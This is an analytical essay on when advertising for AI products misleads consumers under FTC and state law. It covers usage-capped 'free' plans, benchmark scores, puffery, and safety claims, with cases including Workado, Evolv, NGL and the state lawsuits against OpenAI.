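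Microsoft allegedly led people to think they had no cheaper choice when they did, which is almost the reverse of Intuit's deception. Intuit made people who did not qualify for a cheaper product think that they did. If Classic was open to every subscriber who received the emails, the ACCC's case is simpler in one respect, because the regulator does not have to work out how many of them qualified.

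### Which users should count? A hypothetical example

For a capped AI product, the result can depend heavily on which group is counted. In a hypothetical example, a company advertises an assistant with the line "Turn your idea into a video, free". It has 1,000,000 free accounts, and 200,000 of their owners try to make a video. Of those, 130,000 meet a paywall before they finish one, which is 65% of the people who tried but 13% of all free account holders.

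The company could report that only 13% of its free users had this problem (130,000 of 1,000,000). A critic could answer that the problem affected 65% of the people who tried the offer (130,000 of 200,000).

The company might argue that all one million accounts should count, because in the Intuit case the Commission counted all taxpayers and not just those who file online. But the Commission could count all taxpayers because Intuit's rules determined which of them qualified, whether or not they ever opened TurboTax. The 13% figure counts the 800,000 people who never tried to make a video as successes, although nobody knows how they would have fared.

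That makes 13% the lowest possible rate for the whole million. If the other 800,000 had also tried and all had met the paywall, the rate would be 93%. The 65% figure is a better estimate of how often the promise is false. It also fits the Commission's reasoning better, which asked whether the claim was true for the people it addressed. The figure would be too high if those who tried first were enthusiasts who wanted long videos. The company could check this by inviting a random sample of the other users to make a video.

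The right group also depends on the claim. The smaller group is relevant here because the company specifically promised a video. If it had advertised only "a free AI assistant", someone who used the assistant every day to draft emails would have received what the company promised, and her experience should count. The million accounts would then be a sensible starting point, and 13% would be a fairer figure for the share of people who hit this paywall.

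The limit may also reset. Suppose 50,000 of the 130,000 come back the next day and finish their videos without paying. Then 80,000 people, or 40% of those who tried, got no free video. The other 50,000 got one, but they may still have a complaint if the advertisement promised it in minutes.

As in the Intuit case, a regulator would also need to know what viewers believed. Suppose a copy test shows that 40% of viewers expect to be able to finish a video for free. If 65% of those viewers would meet the paywall first, the advertisement misleads 26% of its audience. But if the company states the limit so clearly that only 5% expect to finish one for free, the advertisement misleads about 3% with the same paywall. In a 1973 case against the tyre maker Firestone, an appeals court indicated that misleading 15% of buyers, or even 10%, could be enough to support a finding of deception.

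The company could not count only its account holders either, because the first-contact rule also protects people who noticed the limit on its website and left without signing up.

### Why the comparison with Intuit is weaker for AI assistants

An AI assistant with a usage limit still gives people something for free. Someone who reaches ChatGPT's limit on images has already made some and can still ask questions, whereas a homeowner could not file her return with TurboTax Free Edition at all. The Commission contrasted TurboTax with services that are free to everyone and charge only for extras, and ChatGPT is close to that kind of service. An AI company can therefore make a better case than Intuit that most people understand "free" correctly.

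The limits also depend on what people do and when. Intuit knew exactly which tax situations it excluded, but Anthropic can't know in advance whether a new user will ask for a recipe or upload a 300-page contract. Demand may also be higher on Tuesday morning than on Sunday night, and OpenAI warns that even subscribers to its paid Go plan face temporary restrictions at busy times. A company can reasonably say that no single number would be right for everyone. But it has records of how often people reach its limits, so it should know whether most users run out while doing the task it advertises.

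Users can often discover the limits early. Someone who reaches a cap after ten minutes has lost less than a taxpayer who has typed in a year's income, and may be able to continue after a few hours. Competing assistants are also easy to try. These facts reduce the harm, though not always by much. Someone who reaches the limit halfway through analysing a large spreadsheet, with a deadline that afternoon, has the same reason to pay as the TurboTax customer had.

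Users' early discovery of a limit is a weaker defence to the deception charge itself, because of the first-contact rule, but it is more useful as evidence of what people expect. If most people have used several assistants and run into limits on all of them, they may read "free" in the next advertisement as "free up to a point". A company would need a survey to show this, and the survey should include newcomers. OpenAI now has a billion weekly users, many of whom have probably never compared the terms of two AI plans.

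### Which claims are still vulnerable

"Free plan available, limits apply" is easy to defend if people can read the second half. The companies take a larger risk with more specific promises:

- **A free task that most people can't finish.** The video advertisement is an example.
- **Free access to a named model.** A company might advertise its best model as free when users get three messages before a weaker one takes over. The claim would be literally true, but many people would reasonably expect to be able to use the model for ordinary work.
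- **"Unlimited" use that ordinary customers can exhaust.** The AT&T case suggests that a company can't rescue this claim by continuing to provide a much worse service. Calling the limit a safeguard against abuse does not help if it regularly stops people who are not abusing anything.
- **Multiples such as "20x more".** These are risky when the company doesn't say what it is multiplying, or when another limit prevents most heavy users from getting the full amount.
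- **Renewal notices that leave out a cheaper plan.** The Microsoft case will test this in Australia. American regulators could bring a similar claim, since an omission can be deceptive under Section 5 too.

Changes to a free plan are harder to challenge. If a company truthfully advertises 50 free images a day and a year later cuts the limit to five, the advertisement was not deceptive when people saw it. OpenAI also warns free users that its limits can change. The answer would be different if the company had promised that the plan would stay "free forever", or had kept advertising 50 images after deciding to cut the limit.

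## When is an advertised AI capability misleading for most users?

Suppose a company advertises an AI assistant with a video in which it turns a shoebox of receipts into a year's accounts. A shop owner buys the assistant and is disappointed. There are four likely reasons:

- **The capability does not exist.** The company faked the video, and the assistant can't prepare accounts for anyone.
- **It exists only on a higher tier or setting.** The company filmed its $200 plan, and she bought the $20 one.
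- **It works only for some people or tasks.** The assistant can read printed receipts, but hers are handwritten.
- **It works for everyone, but only some of the time.** One set of accounts in ten contains a serious mistake.

A capability limited by tier, user or task most closely resembles TurboTax Free Edition. The product does what the video showed, but only for some customers, and others may wrongly think they are included. The company usually knows the limit or could find it by testing, while the shop owner may not discover it until she has uploaded her receipts. A regulator might need a survey like Novemsky's to prove deception.

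If an advertised AI capability works for nobody, or fails unpredictably for everybody, the regulator faces the ordinary question of whether the company had adequate evidence for its claim. It does not have to work out which users qualified for the capability.

When failures are random, the share of disappointed users is a poor guide to deception. If an AI assistant gets nine in ten sets of accounts right, a bookkeeper who uses it to prepare ten sets has about a 65% chance of getting at least one with a serious mistake (1 − 0.9¹⁰, if the mistakes are independent). Most such bookkeepers would then have a complaint, even though the product works 90% of the time. A better test is to compare the success rate per task with the rate the advertisement led people to expect. This assistant might fairly be advertised as "drafts your accounts for you to check", but not as "accounts you never have to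 check".

### The FTC's cases on AI capabilities

DiResta (2026) writes in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the FTC now focuses on false statements about AI products and mostly leaves the tools themselves alone. All the companies in the table settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Its detector recognised AI-written text with 98% accuracy | About 53% accuracy on non-academic text | No unsupported claims about such products, and an email to customers |
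| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could do a human lawyer's work | The company had not tested whether it could | $193,000 and a notice to past subscribers |
| Air AI | Buyers of its conversational AI were likely to earn substantial income | Unsupported claims about earnings and performance, and misleading refund guarantees | A ban on selling business opportunities and an $18 million judgment |
| Cox Media and two partners | Their AI targeted advertisements using conversations overheard by smart devices | The service used no voice data | $930,000 for affected customers |

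Cox Media's "Active Listening" service is a clear example of an advertised capability that did not exist. According to the FTC, Cox Media and its partners told small businesses that the service listened to people's conversations in real time, but they were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. They also claimed that people had opted in by accepting the terms of service of various apps. The FTC noted that the service would have broken the law if it had worked as advertised. The agency finalized the settlements on 27 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026). No customer could get what the companies advertised, so the Intuit case adds little here.

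DoNotPay's subscribers could use its product to draw up letters and legal documents. The FTC's main complaint was that the company had never tested whether these were as good as a lawyer's. That is enough to show a lack of substantiation, but it doesn't show how many subscribers received a useless document and how many received a good one, such as a letter about a parking ticket.

Air AI's advertising was largely about money. In a similar case, the FTC alleged that FBA Machine's customers lost more than $15 million on online shops that AI-powered software was supposed to make profitable. Both cases would look much the same if the companies had sold franchises instead of AI.

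Workado's case is the closest to Intuit's. Its detector was a real AI model, but the company had trained or fine-tuned it to classify only academic writing, while its users submitted marketing content, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). A professor checking essays might have got good results from a product that failed a marketing manager. Workado also said it had developed the detector using blog posts and Wikipedia entries, which would have reassured the users for whom it worked badly.

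Workado had claimed 98% accuracy across all types of text, so a test on ordinary text was enough to contradict the claim, and the FTC did not have to find out how many customers were professors.

Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, said the detector "did no better than a coin toss", which may be slightly unfair. The FTC's published analysis gave the detector's accuracy on AI-generated text as 53%. If that is right, it would miss 47 of 100 AI-written articles, while a buyer relying on the advertised 98% would expect it to miss two. But the 53% figure does not measure how often the detector wrongly flagged human writing as AI-generated. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and never flagged human writing would be much more useful than a coin. The 98% claim would be false in either case, but a single accuracy figure means little unless the company also explains what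 it tested.

The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing and will probably require information about both testing and training. The FTC's order against Workado already moves partly in this direction by requiring the company to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim about how well a detector works. The order became final in August 2025 and does not provide for refunds.

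An average can also hide a failure that affects only some people. IntelliVision sold facial recognition software that it described as free of racial and gender bias. In a case that the company settled in late 2024, the FTC alleged that it lacked adequate evidence for that description and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it claimed. A company that advertises such software as working equally well for everyone could not defend that claim by showing that it works for most users, because it could still fail badly for one group.

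None of these cases establishes that a company breaks the law by selling a real AI product that disappoints most of its buyers. Workado comes closest, but the company gave an exact figure that a test could disprove. A company that shows one impressive result and leaves viewers to assume it is typical has made no such express claim. The FTC would have to show what viewers understood the advertisement to mean, and the Intuit case is a better model for that than any of the AI settlements.

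### Why the FTC set aside its Rytr order

Rytr sells an AI writing tool that could generate customer reviews, among other things. In 2024, the FTC alleged that the company was giving people the means to deceive others with fake reviews. Rytr agreed to stop offering a review-writing service. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, dissented, arguing that the FTC was penalising the maker of a general tool because people might misuse it.

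The FTC set aside its order against Rytr on 22 December 2025, after the Trump administration had told it, in the AI Action Plan, to review orders that unduly burden AI innovation. DiResta explained that the FTC had concluded the original complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5. The complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had written anything deceptive, that its tool was inherently deceptive, or that the company knew or had reason to know that subscribers planned to break the law.

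The FTC's decision to set aside the Rytr order gives other AI companies little protection for their own advertising. The Rytr complaint was about what subscribers might do with the tool, not whether it worked as advertised. The FTC made the Cox Media orders final eight months after it set aside the Rytr order, so it is still willing to challenge false claims about AI.

The decision may still influence which cases the FTC chooses. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* describes Ferguson as a longstanding sceptic of using consumer protection law against AI before anyone has shown harm. A commission with that view will find it easier to sue over a false accuracy figure than over an ambiguous video.

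### Apple Intelligence and Tesla's "Full Self-Driving"

Two of the best-known disputes over AI advertising involve expensive products with millions of buyers. In both, the most important of the missing capabilities was unavailable to every buyer.

In June 2024, Apple announced a version of its assistant, Siri, that would answer questions using a person's own messages, emails and calendar. Apple then promoted the feature in advertisements for the iPhone 16, including one in which the actor Bella Ramsey asked Siri for the name of someone from a meeting at a café months earlier. In March 2025, Apple postponed the feature and withdrew that commercial, and buyers began suing.

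An Apple web page had the words "Available Now" above a list of features, some of which Apple had not released. In April 2025, the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's review body, recommended that Apple change or drop the claim. Apple disagreed with the findings but said it would follow the recommendation. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether the advertising was deceptive.

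Nobody who bought an iPhone 16 at its launch could use the new Siri, so there was no group of qualifying customers to compare with everyone else. Apple Intelligence as a whole also did not run on most older iPhones. That limit would matter more in an advertisement for a free software update, because people might not know whether their phones were new enough.

Tesla sold a driver-assistance package as "Full Self-Driving Capability", although drivers had to watch the road and be ready to take over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case over this name and "Autopilot", the name of Tesla's more basic system. In December 2025, the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that both names were misleading. It threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state unless the company corrected its marketing. By then, Tesla had added "Supervised" to the name of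 the more advanced system. In February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and that it would not suspend the licence. Tesla sued the same month to overturn the finding that its advertising had been false.

In August 2025, a federal judge in California certified a class action for some of the state's buyers of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" package. They allege that Tesla misled them by claiming its cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. If some cars needed better computers than others, that claim could be true for some owners and false for others, as in the Intuit case. The "Full Self-Driving" name is simpler to judge, because even people who bought the most expensive package had to supervise the car.

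The DMV case is still useful for judging AI advertising because the headline claim was the product's name. Tesla told drivers to stay attentive, but a warning can't easily correct a name that means the opposite. An AI company that calls its product an "autonomous accountant" and then tells customers to check every figure would have the same problem.

### Benchmark scores that ordinary users may not get

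AI companies often advertise their models with benchmark scores, which measure performance on a fixed set of tasks. A score can be accurate and still mislead buyers if the company tested a different version of the model from the one it sells, or used a setting that most customers don't have.

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 is a well-known example. The company promoted the second-place ranking of its Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. But Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one it released for developers to download. LMArena's operators later said Meta should have made this clearer. When they tested the released version, it ranked 32nd.

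Meta had mentioned in small print on its chart that it had tested a version "optimized for conversationality". This resembles Intuit's disclaimers, since only someone who already suspected a difference would be likely to understand the phrase. Meta's version was more restricted than Free Edition, though, because no developer could download it. But many of the people choosing between downloadable models are engineers, who can run their own tests before they build anything, so a court might expect them to read a chart more carefully than a television viewer reads small print about tax returns.

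A more recent example is less clear. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index at high effort. In this benchmark, AI systems attempt real freelance projects, and the score is the share of projects for which evaluators judge the result to be at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic listed scores of about 21% for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

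"Effort" controls roughly how much work a model does on a task before answering. A company could offer high effort on every plan, only on expensive plans, or only to developers who pay by usage. The score doesn't indicate which applies to Fable 5.2, so it would be wrong to call 41.3% a gated result unless Anthropic's terms show that ordinary subscribers can't choose the same setting.

If subscribers on a $20 plan can choose the high-effort setting, the company has a good answer to the charge that it advertised something they lack. They might still run out of their allowance after a few large projects, since a model that works longer usually uses more of it. If only developers can choose the setting, an advertisement aimed at $20 subscribers would be much closer to Intuit's, because the company would be promoting a result that they could not get with the advertised product.

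It can be easier to establish that users get a different model from the one advertised than that they get the same model with different settings. In late October, a GPT-6 score didn't reflect what free ChatGPT users would get, because OpenAI was still giving them an older and weaker model.

The more important limit on the Remote Labor Index result, which applies on every plan, is that Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional standard on 58.7% of the projects even at high effort. An advertisement that reported the score and explained the test would be accurate. One that promised "freelance work as good as a professional's" would overstate the model's reliability, and the benchmark would be good evidence that the promise was false for most projects like those in the test.

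### What the law requires when results are not typical

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, at 16 CFR Part 255, already address testimonials that feature an unusually good result. If a customer describes how well a product worked for her, people are likely to assume that buyers generally get similar results. An advertiser that can't support that impression should clearly and conspicuously disclose the results people can generally expect. Like the guide on "free", these guides are advisory.

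In the guides' example, a customer says she lost 50 pounds in six months using a diet shake, but most customers lose much less. The company could add that most women who use the shake for six months lose at least 15 pounds. A line such as "results not typical" is usually not enough, because readers still don't know what the typical result is.

Another example in the guides is especially relevant to benchmark settings. A woman says she went from 250 pounds to 140 in six months by drinking the shakes, eating only raw vegetables and exercising vigorously for six hours a day. The FTC accepts this advertisement because she clearly describes the exceptional circumstances, so people are unlikely to expect the same from the shakes alone. It would not accept the advertisement if she said only that she had used the shakes with diet and exercise.

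The phrase "at high effort" has a similar weakness. It is accurate, and an engineer may understand it, but most buyers can't tell from it whether the setting costs a few cents or a hundred dollars more, or whether their plan includes it.

The Endorsement Guides cover many AI advertisements, but they do not directly cover benchmark scores, which are not testimonials. For example, a company might quote a customer whose support team resolves 80% of enquiries with the company's chatbot. If the usual figure is 30%, the company should say so prominently. It probably already has the records to calculate that figure, whereas a diet company may have to follow its customers for months to collect them.

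The FTC has also studied the phrase "up to". In a study it published in 2012, Manoj Hastak and Dennis Murphy showed each of 360 people one of three versions of an advertisement for replacement windows. The first promised savings of "up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills, the second promised 47% without "up to", and the third promised "up to 47%" but added that the average owner saved about 25%. Many people who saw "up to 47%" believed that buyers would typically save the full 47%.

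The study is a useful warning, but only about 120 people saw each version if the groups were equal, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between versions. It also tested only one kind of product. People who have tried several AI tools may be more suspicious of "up to" than people buying windows for the first time in twenty years.

In response, the FTC advised companies that make "up to" claims to have evidence that consumers are likely to achieve the maximum under normal circumstances. In settlements earlier that year, five window companies had agreed not to make such claims about energy savings unless all or almost all buyers were likely to get the maximum.

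A claim that an AI coding tool makes people "up to 10 times faster" would rarely meet this standard. One programmer may finish a routine task in a tenth of the usual time, while another spends the afternoon correcting the tool's mistakes in an old, complicated program. If the median customer saves 20% of their time, the company could advertise that figure. It could also state both numbers, but it would need a copy test to check that people don't remember only the larger one.

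### Can an AI company dismiss its slogans as puffery?

Puffery is the legal term for boasts that ordinary people do not take seriously, such as "the assistant you'll love." Advertisers do not need evidence for puffery, but they do need it for a claim such as "98% accurate."

In July 2026, the FTC released a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. It was acting on an order from President Trump to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) was especially concerned about a Colorado law that can make AI companies liable for discriminatory results. It argued that companies promise, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for the best possible output, so a company that secretly steers its system towards another objective would be deceiving its users, even if it was trying to comply with state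 law.

According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC's evidence of this promise included Anthropic's marketing of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's marketing of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".

Bilal Sayyed, a former FTC official, objected to this step in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), written for the think tank TechFreedom. He called phrases such as "Meet your thinking partner" puffery and argued that if the FTC believes people take a specific promise from them, it needs copy tests, surveys or similar evidence for each company and each claim. The FTC had cited a figure that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replied that this may show people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about how a company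 trained its model.

Sayyed is right about the evidence. In the Intuit case, the FTC had a copy test and a survey as well as the commercials. For its proposed statement, it combined slogans from different companies into a single promise by the whole industry. A person could easily think of Claude as a "thinking partner" and also expect Anthropic to have trained it to be polite and refuse dangerous requests. The FTC accepted that AI systems often pursue several objectives at once and that people often expect this.

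Other critics questioned whether an AI system has a "best" output. The law firm ZwillGen argued that developers have to build accuracy and neutrality into a model, so there is no pure version to suppress. Three advocacy groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, made a similar point in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). They also argued that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which outputs are accurate enough, and compared this to an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a disclaimer. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the whole statement.

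These objections are much weaker against an ordinary capability claim. A court can decide whether Workado's detector was right 98% of the time without a theory of truth. The three advocacy groups themselves accepted that the FTC has ample authority over AI companies' marketing claims.

Under the FTC's proposed statement, hallucinations, the false statements that AI models produce because of their technical limits, are not violations in themselves. But a company could break the law by misrepresenting how likely they are, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) noted. A legal research tool that invents one citation in fifty is therefore not automatically deceptive, but it probably is if the company advertises it as "hallucination-free".

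The FTC took comments until 31 July. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that it has adopted a final policy statement. Even a final statement would not bind courts, so the FTC would still have to prove its interpretation in a case.

Puffery is a better defence for a slogan on its own than for a slogan next to a demonstration. Few people would take "like an expert in your pocket" literally, but if the phrase appears over a video in which the assistant correctly reads a complicated lease, viewers may reasonably conclude that it can read theirs. The law has long treated demonstrations as factual claims. In 1965, the Supreme Court upheld an FTC finding against Colgate-Palmolive over a television commercial in which its shaving cream seemed to soften sandpaper enough to shave it immediately. The company had used plexiglass covered with sand, and real sandpaper of that kind needed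 to soak for about 80 minutes. An AI company that cuts an hour of processing and three failed attempts out of a video takes a similar risk, unless it discloses the editing clearly.

Some phrases are hard to classify. "PhD-level intelligence" sounds like a boast, but people can test a model on questions that scientists with doctorates answer. If a company uses the phrase beside a chart of science scores, buyers could reasonably take it as a claim about those tests. They might also expect the model to be reliable on everyday questions, which the scores may not support. A copy test could show how many people expect this.

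### Does rapid improvement excuse an inaccurate claim?

AI companies can fairly say that their products change faster than windows or shaving cream. A model may fail at a task in March and do it well in June, so a regulator that tests it a year after the advertisement may be testing quite a different product.

AI products change after they are advertised, which is a good reason to test the version that was on sale when the advertisement ran. A later improvement does not excuse a claim that was false at that time, because someone who pays for a year of a service in March can't use June's model until June. The FTC's order requires Workado to have reliable evidence when it makes a claim, and the evidence must be recent enough to support the claim.

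A true claim can also become false when the product changes. A company may test its strongest model, advertise the result, and then move most users to a cheaper model that performs worse. The test no longer supports the unchanged advertisement. A company that updates its models every few weeks therefore needs to repeat its tests or put a date and model name on its claims.

Promises about future features need separate treatment. Apple could honestly have told people that it was working on a new Siri and hoped to release it the following year, and buyers could then have decided how much that hope was worth. Showing the feature working in an advertisement for a phone already on sale is riskier. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a release date, and repeated delays make the next date harder to support.

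Sayyed also raised the defence that many AI services are cheap, frequently used and easy to compare. According to the FTC's 1983 statement, sellers of such products have less reason to deceive because they depend on repeat customers. This is convincing for a chatbot that writes birthday poems, because a customer can see at once that a poem is bad and try a competitor.

It is less convincing when people can't easily judge the result. In a 2025 trial by the AI evaluation group METR, 16 experienced programmers took about 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards estimated that the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but the programmers' mistake shows that even skilled, frequent users can misjudge what a product does for them. Workado's customers were in a worse position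 because they bought the detector to identify AI-written text that they couldn't identify themselves, so they had little chance of noticing when it was wrong.

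## Can a claim that an AI product is safe be judged the same way?

A taxpayer can test the word "free" at checkout, because Intuit either charges her or doesn't. A parent who reads that a chatbot is safe for teenagers has no equivalent test, and the word "safe" doesn't specify which harms, users and conditions the claim covers, or how often the chatbot can fail. A chatbot might refuse to discuss suicide methods with a 15-year-old who asks directly, but discuss them after two hours of role-play, or with a friend who gave his age as 19. If that happens in one conversation in 10,000, parents would disagree about whether the product is safe.

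In the Intuit case, the Commission could compare the headline claim with the number of people who qualified. For a safety claim, a regulator should compare the protection a company promised with the protection it provided, because the number of people hurt is a poor measure of deception. Suppose a company advertises that a filter blocks self-harm advice on every teenager's account, and an engineer switches the filter off by mistake for a month. Even if nobody is harmed, the advertisement was false for every family that relied on it. A teenager may also be hurt by a product whose maker described its limits accurately. Her parents might sue for negligence, but they would have a weak case for deception.

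Deception law is attractive to states that want to sue chatbot companies because they don't have to prove that a chatbot caused a death, which is difficult when the person was already in crisis. The FTC also presumes that safety claims are material, so the argument is mostly about what the company claimed and whether it was true.

### Specific, comparative and general claims

How easily a regulator can challenge a safety claim depends on how much the company has committed itself to.

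| Kind of claim | Example | What usually decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "Our filter blocks bullying messages" | Whether the company had good evidence when it made the claim |
| Comparative | "Safer than other chatbots" | Evidence about both products, ideally from the same test |
| General assurance | "We take safety seriously" | Whether reasonable people take a factual promise from it |

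A specific safety claim needs substantiation, just as the accuracy figures did in the FTC's cases on AI performance. Under a test the FTC set out in a 1972 case against Pfizer, how much evidence an advertiser needs depends partly on the consequences if the claim is false. A company should therefore have stronger evidence for a claim that its filter stops sexual messages to children than for a claim that its chatbot summarises emails well.

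According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responded to lawsuits in October 2026 by saying that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. A court might dismiss "industry-leading" as a boast, but a competitor could check whether many other products lack the protections. A reply to a lawsuit may not count as advertising, although the same words on a sign-up page would.

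General assurances are the hardest to challenge. In 2004 the FTC declined to act against Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced", according to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026). The FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, said that the agency would have had to evaluate the content of the news, a task the First Amendment leaves to the public. A judge would have similar trouble evaluating a company's statement that it cares about safety.

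But where an assurance appears can make it more specific. "Safe" means very little on a company's careers page. When it appears next to a description of the filters on the download page for an app aimed at 13-year-olds, parents could reasonably take it to mean that the filters work.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and other venues, and advertised them as using AI to find weapons. In November 2024 the FTC filed a complaint against the company together with an agreed settlement. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the first count concerned false and unsubstantiated claims about how well the scanners worked.

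The FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised its scanners as able to detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items such as laptops and water bottles. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* adds that the company promised better accuracy than metal detectors and a 70% cut in staffing costs. The FTC said the scanners had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife used in a school stabbing, and had high rates of false alarms. In a passage quoted by EFF, it also called the difference between Evolv's "weapons detection" and metal detection "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners could detect only metal.

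One missed knife disproves a claim that a scanner detects "all weapons". It would be little evidence for or against a claim that the scanner detects 95% of them, which a regulator could test only by sending many weapons through it.

A scanner can also fail in two ways, by missing weapons or by stopping people who have none, and a company can reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Suppose 1,000 pupils walk through a scanner each morning, a pupil brings in a knife once every 100 school days, and the scanner wrongly stops 5% of pupils without one. Staff would search about 50 harmless bags a day, or about 5,000 for every knife brought to the school. After so many false alarms, they may search less carefully. If Evolv had advertised only that its scanners rarely missed a weapon, the claim might have been true but of little use to a school. According to the FTC, Evolv's advertising promised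 that the scanners would both detect weapons and ignore harmless items.

The FTC said the proposed settlement would bar Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products' ability to detect weapons by using AI. According to DataGuidance, the restrictions also covered claims about test results and labour costs, and schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them. Evolv denied wrongdoing, Government Technology reported in *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*. The FTC could not get refunds because it had sued under Section 13(b), so the right to cancel was a useful remedy for schools that felt misled.

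Most schools seem to have stayed with Evolv after the FTC's action. According to NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action*, schools and venues reported high satisfaction and successful detections. These reports are some evidence that the scanners are useful, but weak evidence that they are safe to rely on, because a school that hears about every false alarm still won't learn about a missed knife unless somebody finds or uses it.

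### NGL's promise to filter out bullying

NGL Labs ran an app that let teenagers receive anonymous messages from friends and followers. The company marketed it as a "safe space for teens" with "world class AI content moderation", according to Security Magazine's *FTC bans NGL from offering AI app to minors*. It also claimed that its AI understood the meaning of emojis.

In 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office alleged that NGL's technology did not filter out bullying and that the company knew bullying was common on its app, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Reaches Settlement with NGL Labs Over Children's Privacy*. Parents and teachers had complained of threats and sexually explicit messages, and media outlets that tested the app had found the same problems. *FTC Introduces Novel Ban in Its Settlement with NGL Labs* reports that NGL allegedly changed neither its marketing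 nor its AI in response.

A regulator could have struggled to challenge the phrase "safe space for teens" on its own. NGL made the case much easier by saying that it filtered out bullying, because anyone could test that by sending a bullying message. Still, one message that gets through proves only that the filter is imperfect. The allegations that bullying was common and that NGL knew about it matter more, because they concern how often the filter failed.

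ICPEN's *FTC order will ban NGL Labs and its founders* reported that NGL and two co-founders agreed to pay $5 million and stop offering the app to anyone under 18. The payment also settled allegations about fake messages, subscriptions and children's data, under laws that the FTC listed in its guidance for businesses. The $5 million therefore doesn't show how much a company would pay for a false safety claim alone.

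Because NGL and Evolv both settled, no court decided whether their safety claims were deceptive. The ban on young users goes further than correcting an advertisement. Disclosing that the filter often failed would have informed parents, but teenagers might have used the app anyway.

### Chatbots marketed as safe for children

The same kind of claim is now at issue in much larger cases. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. The table separates plaintiffs' allegations from what judges or juries have decided. It includes one social media case because that case is the closest thing to a verdict on this kind of claim.

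| Case | Main allegation | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A chatbot contributed to a boy's suicide | A judge let most claims proceed in May 2025; the parties later settled |
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | The company marketed Character.AI as safe for young users while exposing them to harm | No known ruling on the allegations; the company is in bankruptcy |
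| Florida v. OpenAI | OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while hiding serious risks | Allegations only |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and testing | Allegations only |
| New Mexico v. Meta | Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew otherwise | Jury verdict against Meta |

Kentucky's case against Character.AI shows how a product's design can contribute to its net impression. The state says that some of the company's chatbots imitated characters from Paw Patrol and Sesame Street, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). A parent who sees a cartoon dog may assume that someone has checked that the app is suitable for young children, even if the company never says so. The state also alleges that some chatbots carried labels such as "therapists" and gave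 minors mental health advice. It is easier to prove that such a label is misleading, since a chatbot has no professional licence.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Some of the company statements the state quoted are much more useful to its case than others. OpenAI's website said that safety is "core to our mission", which would be very hard to prove false. A LinkedIn advertisement aimed at parents made a much more specific promise, that "always-on teen safety protections" were built into ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. "Always-on" would be false if the protections switched off in long conversations, or never started for teenagers whom OpenAI took for adults.

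The state needs evidence about this specific promise. To argue that OpenAI's assurances were false, it cited a study in which AI chatbots made errors or misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers about world events. That is relevant to a claim of accuracy, but it does not show whether ChatGPT protects a teenager who is thinking about suicide. To show that, the state would have to test accounts registered to teenagers or obtain OpenAI's records of how often its protections failed. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's attorney general also alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. Documents that proved this would be much stronger evidence than the news study.

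Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and encourages some users to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of not adequately disclosing known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

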